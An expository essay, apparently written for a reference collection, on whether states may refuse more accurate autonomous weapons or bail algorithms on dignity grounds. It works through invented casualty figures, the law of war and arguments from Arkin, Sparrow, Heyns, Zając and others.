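# Whether a more accurate machine may be refused on dignity grounds at the cost of lives

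## The choice between a more accurate machine and a human who decides

Armed forces already use weapons that find and strike targets without a person approving each strike, and many courts in the United States consult software that predicts how a defendant will behave if released before trial. Both kinds of machine may come to make fewer mistakes than people do. Some philosophers, lawyers and campaigners raise the dignity objection, which holds that a machine still must not decide who dies or goes to jail, because leaving the decision to a machine fails to respect the worth of the person it affects. If the objection is right and the machine is more accurate, respecting dignity means that more people die or lose their freedom by mistake.

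### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an army is about to carry out 1,000 strikes, each against one intended target. If humans decide when to fire, they will wrongly kill 50 civilians. If a machine decides, it will wrongly kill 30. On these invented figures, an army that leaves the decision with humans accepts 20 more civilian deaths than it had to.

The 50 deaths give a human baseline of 5 wrongful deaths per 100 strikes. This baseline is the error rate of the whole human process that the machine would replace. A strike usually passes through analysts and commanders before anyone fires, so the machine has to beat their combined performance under real conditions. Outperforming one exhausted nineteen-year-old would prove little, and the machine should not have to outperform an ideal soldier who does not exist.

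A wrongly killed civilian is a false positive, an attack on someone who should have been left alone. A false negative is a failure to attack someone who should have been attacked, such as a fighter who escapes and kills the next day. The example assumes that humans and the machine make the same number of false negatives. Without that assumption, a machine could have fewer false positives just by firing less often, and one that never fired would have none.

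### What the machines do

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use definitions close to this one, as Lundgren and Wood show in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, for example. The weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who switched it on does not know in advance exactly what will set it off, or when or where. The ICRC resists the shorthand that such a machine "decides", on the ground that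 a human always makes the decision to launch.

The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers landmines, and Lundgren and Wood complain that, read literally, it also covers combat dogs and a chatbot that picks out foreign social media users and posts messages at them. Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad definition is the better starting point for the dispute about dignity, because the objection concerns who or what picks the target, and a machine can pick a target without understanding anything.

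A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon, although neither has anyone on board. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by what the human specifies. The drone's operator chooses a particular armoured vehicle, on a particular street corner, to attack at that moment. The user of an autonomous weapon supplies a technical description of a type of vehicle, an area of some square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours, and the weapon selects and attacks the targets that match.

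When software only recommends targets, a person still chooses whether to attack, even if the software sifts far more data than any analyst could read. ICRC's *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* lists these decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons and warns that people may rely too much on their outputs. Weapons that a person supervises fall in between. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area. A commander can turn it off, but it counts as autonomous because it still selects and attacks targets on its own. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, also counts as autonomous, since no supervisor can monitor and react as well as it does.

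Most autonomous weapons in use today attack missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and with a human watching. The machine in the 1,000-strike example goes well beyond these because it has to tell fighters from civilians. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely. The article covers the November treaty negotiations in Geneva, which ended without a commitment to binding rules.

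After an arrest, a judge has to decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. A bail algorithm estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released, based on how earlier defendants with similar charges, ages, past convictions and missed court dates behaved after release. Usually the judge sees this risk score and is free to ignore it. If the machine decided instead, it would release everyone below some threshold and detain the rest. Researchers have compared rules of this sort with real judges using court records from New York City. A false positive here is a person in jail who would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble, and a false negative is a released person who misses court or commits a crime. "More accurate" can therefore mean fewer people in jail, less crime, or some of each.

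### What the law of war requires

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, limits how armies may fight. Three of its rules apply to every attack.

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are off limits unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do. So are fighters who are surrendering, or who are too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves.
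- **Proportionality.** An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Under the rule of proportionality, a strike can be lawful even if the attacker foresees that it will kill civilians. The 50 and the 30 in the example exclude those deaths and count only mistakes.

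On the ICRC's reading of the law, before commanders activate an autonomous weapon, they must satisfy themselves that every strike it might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That may be possible when the target is a type of enemy submarine, which stays a military object whatever it is doing. It is harder when the targets are people, because their legal protection can depend on what they are doing and why. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may also look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise a rifle to fire.

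### Objections that better machines would answer, and objections they would not

The worry about the surrendering soldier is an accuracy-dependent objection, because it would no longer apply if the machine made few enough mistakes. An accuracy-independent objection would apply even to a machine that made none. The ICRC drew much the same distinction in 2018, between objections that rest on the limits of technology and objections that do not depend on what technology can do.

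Only objections that pass this test can put dignity in conflict with saving lives. In the example, the human would wrongly kill 50 civilians. A critic who cares only about error rates refuses the machine if it would wrongly kill 70, which saves 20 people, and accepts it if it would wrongly kill 30, so this critic's principle never leads to more deaths. Someone who holds the dignity objection refuses the machine in both cases, and would still refuse it if it wrongly killed no one. Their refusal leads to more deaths as the machine becomes more accurate, with 20 additional deaths if the machine would kill 30 and 50 if it would kill none.

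A critic might apply a stricter standard of "few enough" to a machine than to the people it would replace, saying that 30 wrongful deaths are still too many for the machine even though humans cause 50. That stricter standard needs a reason. One possible reason is doubt about the numbers, since perhaps the 30 came from a test range and the 50 from a battlefield. That doubt is reasonable, and evidence could remove it. A critic who trusts the figures and still wants the stricter standard must think that a death by machine error is worse than a death by human error, and that objection is no longer about accuracy.

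Several well-known objections look different after sorting:

- **Hacking and spoofing.** An enemy who can deceive a weapon's sensors can make it kill the wrong people. This is accuracy-dependent, provided that errors an enemy causes count as errors.
- **Legal duty.** The ICRC argues that the law addresses its rules to human beings, who must judge the lawfulness of an attack themselves and cannot delegate that judgement. No improvement in sensors would answer this, although the same paper relies at least as heavily on what machines cannot reliably recognise.
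- **Easier wars.** Leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may start more wars. A flawless weapon could make this worse, so the objection passes the test. Yet what it counts is still deaths, and it sets lives lost in extra wars against lives saved within each one. Dignity does not come into it.

The third case shows that the no-mistakes test is slightly too loose. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use a stricter test, looking for objections that would still count if autonomous weapons gave the best available outcome, in which the just cause won with the fewest civilian and military casualties on both sides. The dignity objection is one of these. Philosophers call such objections deontological, meaning that they limit what anyone may do even for the sake of a better result.

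Responsibility is harder to place. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that waging war is wrong unless someone can justly answer for the enemy deaths it causes, and that nobody could justly answer for deaths caused by a sufficiently sophisticated autonomous weapon. Two of the three authors replied in earlier work that this argument loses its force against a flawless machine, because if nothing ever goes wrong, it hardly matters that nobody could take the blame. That reply seems to overlook that Sparrow's premise covers every enemy death, including those that were not mistakes. Sparrow makes this clearer in later work, where he shifts from blame to respect and argues that an attacker owes even an enemy some recognition as a person.

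Other writers openly make objections that would hold even if the machine made no mistakes. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether machines can meet the requirements of the law of war and concludes that, even if they could, the rights to life and dignity would rule out full autonomy. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argues that autonomous weapons could fully comply with the law of war and still conflict with its humanitarian spirit.

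### What "dignity" means

The word "dignity" has several senses, and Sharkey (2018) counts this ambiguity as a reason not to rest the whole case against autonomous weapons on dignity. The sense that matters most in this debate comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant. He used the word for the worth of a person, who, unlike a thing with a price, cannot be replaced by something of equal value. Nobody has to earn this worth, and an enemy soldier has as much of it as a child.

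This leads to the rule that we must never treat a person merely as a means. The most important word is "merely". Anyone who hires a plumber uses her as a means to a dry kitchen, but she has agreed to the job and can turn it down. A swindler treats his victim as a tool or an obstacle in a plan she never had the chance to accept.

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine can treat people only as objects. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who argue that programming a robot to kill a human treats a rational being "as if it were merely an object". Human Rights Watch adds that the machine kills without being able to understand the value of a human life. In The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker says that proponents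 mostly assert the violation strongly instead of explaining how it works. He also notes that the moral use of the word "dignity" became common only after the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The missing explanation is the more serious complaint, because a recent idea can still be correct.

In the 1,000-strike example, the error count covers only civilians, but the dignity objection applies to everyone the machine selects, including combatants whom the law allows an army to kill. Using the machine spares 20 civilians and exposes all 1,000 intended targets to the alleged wrong. Kant's idea of dignity does not obviously favour either side. Someone may argue that human worth cannot be added up, so 20 fewer deaths cannot justify treating anyone as an object. But each of those 20 civilians has that same worth, and it would be odd to honour it by letting them die.

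### Refuse, use or combine

One answer is to refuse the machine and accept the 20 extra deaths, on the view that some ways of deciding to kill are wrong no matter how many lives they save. The opposite answer is to use the machine, either because the dignity objection fails or because it has merit but doesn't outweigh 20 lives.

Many people would rather avoid the choice by having the machine propose and a person approve or reject. The ICRC's 2018 report points this way when it asks for enough human control to keep a close link between a person's intention and the resulting attack. Answers can also vary with the target. The ICRC now wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, under human supervision and within strict limits.

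It is not obvious how many civilians the machine and a human together would kill. If the person approves everything the machine proposes, the figure stays at 30, and it is hard to say what their approval added. If the person often overrules the machine, they might catch some of its errors and bring the figure below 30, or they might reintroduce human errors that the machine had removed and push the figure up towards 50.

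## The argument that states must use weapons that kill fewer civilians

The case for using the more accurate machine takes four steps.

1. A state at war must not kill civilians needlessly. A death is needless if the state could have achieved the same military aim without it and at no great cost.
2. The machine achieves the same military aim as human soldiers and kills fewer civilians.
3. The machine has no other cost serious enough to outweigh the lives it saves.
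4. So the state must use the machine.

On this argument, the 20 extra deaths from leaving the 1,000 strikes to humans are needless. Someone who holds the dignity objection can agree that needless deaths are wrong and that the machine is more accurate, but they reject premise 3 because they think selection by a machine is seriously bad in itself. The argument would also fail, regardless of dignity, if the machine did not save lives in practice.

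### Why a machine might kill fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin (2010), in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no need to protect itself, so its commander can let it wait and risk losing it. It also feels no fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information into a story they already believe, and Arkin thinks this is probably one reason the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots need not do this, and they could combine information from more sensors faster than any person could.

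Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Angry soldiers were about twice as likely to behave unethically. These answers are a good reason not to idealise human decision-makers. But they don't provide a baseline for comparing humans with machines, because how often soldiers mistreat civilians is weak evidence of how often a strike kills the wrong person.

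Arkin hopes that making robots cautious would not reduce their military performance. A state has to check this by counting the fighters who escape as well as the civilians who die before it can say that the machine achieves the same aim.

Greater accuracy is easiest to achieve where few civilians are at risk. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepts that autonomous weapons might become more reliable than people against warships, aircraft and tanks in a confined area, because these have distinctive silhouettes and radar or heat signatures. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026 according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), tracks drones and other aerial threats and automatically aims guns at them. But fights against drones or submarines endanger few civilians, so a more accurate machine would save few. To save many,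 it would have to be more accurate in towns, against fighters who dress like civilians. Sparrow thought that unlikely for the foreseeable future. Machine vision has improved a great deal since then, and only testing under battle conditions can show whether it has improved enough.

### Risk to soldiers and risk to civilians

Some arguments for a duty to use unmanned weapons appeal to the safety of the attacker's own troops. In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser defended a "principle of unnecessary risk", that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to deadly risks it could avoid without compromising the mission. He concluded that an air force must replace piloted aircraft with remotely piloted drones if it would lose no significant capability. He did not extend this duty to autonomous weapons, because he thought the principled objections to them were strong enough to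 override it.

In the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Erich Riesen argues that the principle should be extended to cover psychological harm and guilt, which drone operators can suffer even when they are in no physical danger. On this view, a machine only has to obey the law of war as well as human-operated weapons do, so if humans and the machine would each wrongly kill 50 civilians, the state should still use the machine.

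That makes the operator's welfare a good tie-breaker, but it is not evidence that the machine spares civilians. It might even favour a machine that spares operators and kills more civilians. Simpson and Müller (2015) hold in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that a state may not raise the risk to the other side's civilians to lower the risk to its own soldiers.

Simpson and Müller also do not argue that a lower death toll is enough by itself. They discuss an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the remaining million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The second policy saves more lives, yet it seems wrong because it makes a million people less safe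 for the benefit of everyone else.

They argue that a good enough autonomous weapon is more like a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new risk, but the villagers are safer with it if it prevents more drownings than it is expected to cause. The weapon is acceptable on the same grounds if it exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and if its makers reduce that risk as far as the technology allows. The attacker's soldiers gain even more because they leave the battlefield altogether, but civilians have little reason to object to that if they are safer too.

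Suppose that humans would wrongly kill 25 people in towns and 25 in villages, while the machine would kill 2 in towns and 28 in villages because its training included few villages. The machine would reduce the total from 50 to 30 but put villagers in more danger, much like the million people in Lenman's second policy. A state that relies on Simpson and Müller's argument therefore has to know how the machine's errors are distributed across groups, as well as how many people it would wrongly kill in total.

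The dam also differs from the weapon because nature sends the flood, whereas the state that offers the safer machine is the one that would otherwise send the soldiers. Sparrow makes a related point about the claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army. Even if they did, he argues, people choosing between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right about consent, so a safer weapon cannot justify an unjust war. But civilians who will be attacked either way still have good reason to want the attacker to use the safer weapon.

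Sparrow also objects that outperforming soldiers is too low a standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard is perfection, which we can reasonably demand of soldiers even though they seldom achieve it. On his view, sending a machine that will predictably fail makes sense only if nothing matters except the number of dead. But a government that sends humans on 1,000 strikes can also predict about 50 failures, and it has no perfect way of fighting to choose instead. Someone can believe that other things matter too and still think that saving 20 lives is a strong reason to send the machine.

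Simpson and Müller mainly defend the claim that states *may* use such weapons. The conclusion that states *must* use them also requires that using the machine is a reasonable precaution and that refusing it would be a failure of care. A critic who thinks the machine violates dignity will deny that the precaution is reasonable, just as few people think a state must torture prisoners to get intelligence that would protect civilians.

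### What Article 57 requires

Part of the argument is already law. Under the rule of precaution in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack". "Means" are weapons, and "methods" are ways of using them, such as attacking a factory at night when it is empty. This clause is meant to limit incidental harm to civilians. The 50 and the 30 are mistakes, so the separate duty to check the target applies to them more directly.

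Suppose a commander has a human crew and the machine ready, either would destroy the target, and good evidence shows that the machine is less likely to hit civilians. Article 57 then favors using the machine. The word "feasible" gives the commander some discretion, since states commonly take it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances. A commander with only ten of the machines, for example, could save them for attacks where they would spare more people.

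Article 57 makes no exception for dignity, but it does not settle the dispute about dignity because it governs only the choice among lawful weapons. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, a commander could not cite the duty of precaution to justify using one. The dispute would then be about whether states should have agreed to the ban.

On the usual reading, Article 57 does not oblige a state to buy better weapons. It applies to people planning an attack, who can only choose from the weapons they have. Article 36 of the same treaty requires a state to check whether the use of any new weapon it develops or buys would be unlawful, but does not require it to acquire the most accurate ones. So an army with only unguided artillery does not break the law by failing to buy guided missiles, though it must call off any attack it cannot carry out lawfully with the artillery.

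Morally, it is harder to separate a duty to use the machine from a duty to buy it. A rich state could avoid the duty to use the machine by never buying it, and the 20 civilians would still die. A duty to buy would still depend on the price, because the same money might save more civilians if spent on better intelligence or training.

### The position of the United States

The United States has made the humanitarian argument in the Geneva talks for years. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) drew on existing military practice to identify ways in which autonomy in weapons could protect civilians. A follow-up statement, the United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), gave five examples:

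- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
- less need to fire immediately in self-defence

Of the items on the list, only automated targeting clearly takes the choice of target away from a person. Information about civilians or the likely effects of an attack could go to a human commander instead. The list is therefore a stronger case for using more computing in warfare than for using autonomous weapons.

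In a 2019 paper, the United States maintained that the existing law of war already provides a comprehensive framework for autonomy in weapons. U.S. policy has not required a person to approve every strike. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* describes a Defense Department directive that calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

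The United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules when the latest conference opened in Geneva in November 2026 (Le Poidevin, 2026, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). The humanitarian argument is a reason to oppose a total ban, but not to oppose binding rules in general. Simpson and Müller infer from their own version of the argument that public authorities have a duty to regulate how these weapons are designed and made.

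### Comparing the machine with the right alternative

Ord (2014) points out in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria* that whether a new weapon spares civilians depends on what it replaces. Drones probably spare civilians when they replace high-altitude bombers, because they can fly closer and see better, but they might not when they replace ground troops. In preliminary figures Ord cites for Pakistan from 2004 to 2010, drones did better even than ground troops, killing one civilian for every 17 intended targets, while Pakistan's special forces killed one for every 4 and its army one for every 3. The counts of civilian deaths are disputed, and the forces may have faced different tasks. A human operator also authorised the drones' attacks, so the figures are not evidence for autonomous weapons.

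A similar question applies to the machine in the 1,000-strike example. The 50 wrongful deaths might be caused by soldiers who are frightened, in danger and relying on their own eyes. Much of what Arkin finds attractive in robots is available without autonomy if a remote operator has the machine's sensors and software, because the operator is safe, the drone is expendable, and the computer can still combine the information. Riesen argues that robots can take risks and use non-lethal force, but he concedes that this applies equally to remotely controlled vehicles.

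If this assisted human would wrongly kill 35 civilians, refusing the autonomous machine would lead to 5 more deaths, not 20. If the assisted human would wrongly kill 28, the duty to avoid needless deaths favours using the human. Assistance may help most when time is short. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* notes that people under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information, and that autonomous technology could, in theory, help them get unbiased information in time. Assistance would not remove anger or slow reactions, but these might account for only a few of the 50 deaths.

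A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that an assisted human is sometimes unavailable. Sparrow notes that enemies can jam the link between a drone and its operator, that submarines have to keep radio silence, and that some fights may become too fast for human reactions. The choice would then be between the machine, soldiers on the spot, and no attack. This reply works only where those conditions hold, so it cannot support a general duty to hand targeting to machines. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), which favours comparing machines with humans by results, puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. That seems fair, since the state has test data that the civilians lack.

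### Whether safer weapons cause more wars

So far the number of strikes has stayed fixed at 1,000. But if a state loses fewer soldiers and spends less money in war, it may fight more often. Total deaths could then rise even as deaths per strike fall.

Suppose a state fights ten wars over a long period, with 1,000 strikes in each. Each war also kills 200 civilians in other ways, such as disease, hunger and strikes that are lawful despite the expected civilian deaths. The machine prevents none of these deaths. Now suppose the machine makes war cheap enough for the state to fight one more.

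| Civilian deaths (invented figures) | Humans, 10 wars | Machine, 10 wars | Machine, 11 wars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistaken strikes | 500 | 300 | 330 |
| Other causes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Total | 2,500 | 2,300 | 2,530 |

The machine increases total civilian deaths if it raises the number of wars by more than about 9%. This break-even point is the number of lives saved per war divided by the number of civilians who still die in each war, or 20/230. If mistaken strikes were the only cause of civilian deaths, it would be 20/30, or about 67%. The objection is therefore strongest when mistaken strikes cause a small share of civilian deaths.

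Economists would describe a state's response by its elasticity, the percentage change in the number of wars divided by the percentage change in their cost. Ord says such elasticities typically lie between zero and one. An elasticity of 0.25 and a 40% fall in cost would produce the 10% increase in the table. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the actual elasticity.

Nathan Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, doubts that fear of casualties is the main deterrent to war. The United States could bomb several Caribbean countries into surrender at almost no risk to its forces, but the political, economic and moral consequences are enough to stop it. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Wood adds that some additional wars would be good. During the Rwandan genocide, which killed at least half a million people in about 100 days, outside powers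 stayed away largely because nineteen American servicemen had died in Somalia the year before.

The Rwandan example weakens Wood's other point. If nineteen deaths could keep the United States out of Rwanda, casualties restrain some governments, and may keep them out of bad wars as well as good ones. Wood could answer that other deterrents already keep such governments out of most bad wars. That may be true of conquering Barbados, but it is less obvious for wars that a government has persuaded itself are just.

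Riesen and Wood both object that the argument would also count against body armour and field hospitals, which also reduce soldiers' deaths. Ord accepts the comparison but argues that battlefield medicine may have caused additional wars, and that we overlook this because medicine looks harmless. He also lists reasons why the net effect of autonomous weapons might be smaller than it seems. Fewer deaths among the attacker's soldiers are a benefit in themselves, and the attacker's losses may rise again once the enemy has the same weapons. Autonomous weapons may also add little to the effect of remotely piloted drones, whose operators are already out of danger.

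The possibility of more wars matters much more to a government deciding whether to develop or buy the machine than to a commander who already has it. A commander already at war is unlikely to start another by choosing the more accurate of two available weapons, so the 20 lives count in full. A government has to consider how owning the machine will affect its own and its rivals' future decisions to fight. It could consistently order commanders who have the machine to use it and still support a treaty under which no country would have it.

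## The claim that being killed by a machine wrongs the target

Many people who hold the dignity objection think that being killed by a machine wrongs a person in a way that being killed by a human soldier would not, even when the law allows the killing. They disagree about what the wrong is and who suffers it. In the 1,000-strike example, the people wronged could be the 1,000 intended targets, the 30 civilians the machine kills by mistake, or both.

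### Why some campaigners put dignity first

The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions won treaties in 1997 and 2008 by presenting those weapons as indiscriminate, meaning that they harm civilians and soldiers alike. Campaigners then made the same argument against autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, advise them to make dignity their main argument instead.

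Rosert and Sauer agree that machines cannot yet tell civilians from fighters. But they worry that if machines learn to do so, campaigners who object only to the weapons hitting civilians will have no objection left, and may have to settle for restrictions, such as allowing the weapons only at sea. Objecting only on these grounds also suggests that there is nothing wrong with sending machines to kill soldiers, which Rosert and Sauer deny, since soldiers have dignity too.

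So they want campaigners to rely on an objection that would hold however accurate the machines became. That is sensible advice for someone who already accepts the objection, but it is no evidence that the objection is correct. They also answer the complaint that "dignity" is vague by pointing out that the law of war relies on other vague terms, such as "unnecessary suffering". This is only a partial answer, because people who disagree about which suffering is unnecessary can still agree that burns hurt, whereas the dispute about dignity is over whether the machine does its target any additional wrong.

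### Treating a person as data

In a 2013 report to the UN, Christof Heyns, then its independent expert on unlawful killings, wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, nothing else could justify using them, even if they saved lives overall. He later called such killing "death by algorithm". On the ICRC's blog, the philosopher and diplomat Ariadna Pop quotes his view that it treats people like "pests or objects".

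The argument is that respecting people means treating them as individuals, but a machine registers only sensor readings that do or don't fit a profile. On this view, the machine therefore kills a person as what Rosert and Sauer call a "data point".

*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) summarises a legal argument by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks that the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, need interpretation. Under ICRC guidelines, for example, civilians lose their protection only if what they do is harmful enough, causes the harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Somebody has to judge what the act means. Heyns's report cites Asaro for the conclusion that every death without such a human judgement is arbitrary.

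Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, replies that a process which reliably picks out lawful targets must be responding to whatever makes them lawful, so it can't be arbitrary. He is right if "arbitrary" means "for no good reason". Asaro might mean that nobody considered the case, which would be true of even a flawless machine. But then he has to explain why the target is owed that consideration, since an enemy soldier targeted by a human with a rifle has no chance to question the rule or ask for an exception, as a defendant in court does.

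Zając also denies that a lawful machine would treat people as objects. He argues that soldiers shoot at threats, and while a threat lasts they have to ignore nearly everything else about the person. The machine would do the same, and would stop if the person surrendered, an option nobody gives vermin. This argument fits a firefight better than an attack on a barracks, where the sleeping soldiers threaten nobody at that moment. Yet the law permits that attack too, because it sorts people in war into categories, and belonging to the enemy's forces is enough to make these soldiers lawful targets.

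*Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) explains that in policing, unlike in war, human rights law allows the state to kill only because of what a person is doing, such as threatening someone's life. The complaint about profiles is therefore stronger against an armed police robot than against a battlefield weapon.

The dignity complaint would apply even if the machine were perfectly accurate, and it covers everyone the machine selects as a target, including the 30 civilians it mistakes for fighters. It does not obviously cover bystanders who die in a lawful strike, since the machine never classified them as targets. The 30 also have a much larger complaint, that they should not have died at all, and the 50 civilians whom humans would have killed could make the same complaint.

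### Killing without understanding what a life is worth

Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that a machine cannot be moral and can only follow its programmers' values. Perišić reports that they compare an autonomous weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has the right characteristics and behaves in the right way. Zając quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch as saying that before taking a life, one must truly understand its value and the significance of its loss. On this view, no machine can do so, and a machine therefore violates the dignity of anyone it kills.

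Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks what kind of understanding the critics have in mind. Engineers could build a machine that ranked human life above every other goal and killed less readily than an exhausted soldier. Haiden suspects that such a machine would not satisfy Heyns, and infers that the understanding he wants requires consciousness, because a machine without it might calculate the value of a life but could not feel the gravity of ending one.

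If Haiden is right, the objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake, but it would no longer apply if machines became conscious. It is also the broadest of the objections. Bystanders' lives are worth as much as fighters' lives, so it covers the intended targets, civilians killed by mistake and those who die as a lawful side effect.

Zając thinks the requirement is too demanding for humans. Hardly any soldiers in history, even those who fought well for a just cause, have killed in such a state of mind, and nobody can inspect a soldier's thoughts to check. In his view, people have a right to be treated in certain ways, but no right to have others think or feel certain things about them. The people who write the rules of war need to appreciate the value of life, but those who follow the rules can protect it without appreciating it each time.

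Docherty could require only that the killer be *able* to understand, which would still rule out machines but not unreflective soldiers. She would then have to say what the target gains from an ability the soldier never uses. One possible answer is that the soldier might have used it to let the target live.

### Losing the chance of mercy

Heyns objects that the target of an autonomous weapon cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. In his 2013 report, he admits that human soldiers are capable of depravity, but some also show "grace and compassion". He fears that if armies replace soldiers with machines that only ever meet the minimum standard, we may give up hope of a better world.

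Mercy here means sparing someone whom the law allows you to kill. Accepting a surrender is different, because the law requires it. A flawless machine would accept every surrender, and Haiden suggests that surrendering to one might be safer than surrendering to humans, who sometimes abuse and torture prisoners.

Losing that chance of mercy affects only lawful targets. Civilians don't need mercy, because nobody is allowed to attack them. A civilian might talk a human soldier out of a mistake, but the human baseline of 50 wrongful deaths already reflects this.

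Zając regards mercy as the only dignity argument that is both valid and distinct from worries about accuracy or consequences, but he denies that anyone has a right to it. His main example is Ulysses Grant, the Union general in the American Civil War, who held back his artillery as the Confederates fled Richmond across a bridge. Grant "had not the heart" to fire on them, and he expected to capture them soon. His own soldiers bore the risk of that mercy, because over the next week they fought the same troops in some of the most desperate combat of the war, while Grant worried that the Confederates would escape and become guerrillas. A private knows far less than Grant did about the likely consequences of mercy, and has no authority to make comrades bear them.

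Saxton (2016) reaches a similar conclusion in *(Un)Dignified Killer Robots?*. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, he treats compassion in battle as admirable but beyond what morality requires, especially when it endangers one's own troops.

Zając concedes that child soldiers are a harder case. He cites a story told by Paul Scharre, whose small unit was watching a village when the Taliban used a child of about six to spot its position. Killing the child might have saved the mission and perhaps the soldiers' lives, but the soldiers refused to consider it. Zając thinks that because no soldier's life would be at stake, armies could program machines to spare children, whom a sensor might recognise by height. He also predicts that robots would make poorly trained fighters useless, so commanders would stop sending children to fight. This prediction seems optimistic, because such commanders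 already place little value on children's lives.

The comparison of deaths can include some of the value of mercy. Suppose human soldiers would spare 15 of the 1,000 intended targets out of mercy, and the machine would spare none. Using the machine would then save 20 civilians but kill 15 more enemy fighters, leaving aside anyone those fighters would have gone on to kill. This is a good reason to count enemy deaths as well as civilian ones. That leaves the dignity objection with the claim that a target is owed the chance of mercy even if no soldier would have shown any. Neither Heyns nor anyone else has given much of an argument for that claim.

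### The martial contract

Skerker and colleagues begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other, since people normally have a right not to be killed. They rely on the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, under which soldiers on both sides have the same permission to fight, whichever side's cause is just. On their account, people who volunteer for the armed forces give up the right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and in return gain permission to target those soldiers. This "martial contract" is a model of what soldiers accept by taking on their role, not an agreement they sign. Under it, each side's soldiers can protect their own country without wronging the enemies they kill.

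A soldier can give up this right only to someone who can hold duties in return. A duty-bearer has to recognise rules as *moral* rules, not just obey them, and appreciate what another person's life means to that person. Skerker and colleagues think this appreciation requires having projects of one's own and knowing that one will die. A machine has neither, so no soldier can give it permission to kill.

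An officer also cannot pass his own permission on to the machine. A client who shows her accountant her finances has not allowed him to send them to another firm. An officer who sends a machine to choose and kill targets breaks the contract, as he would by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic killers. A rifle does not raise the same problem, because the soldier holding it picks the target.

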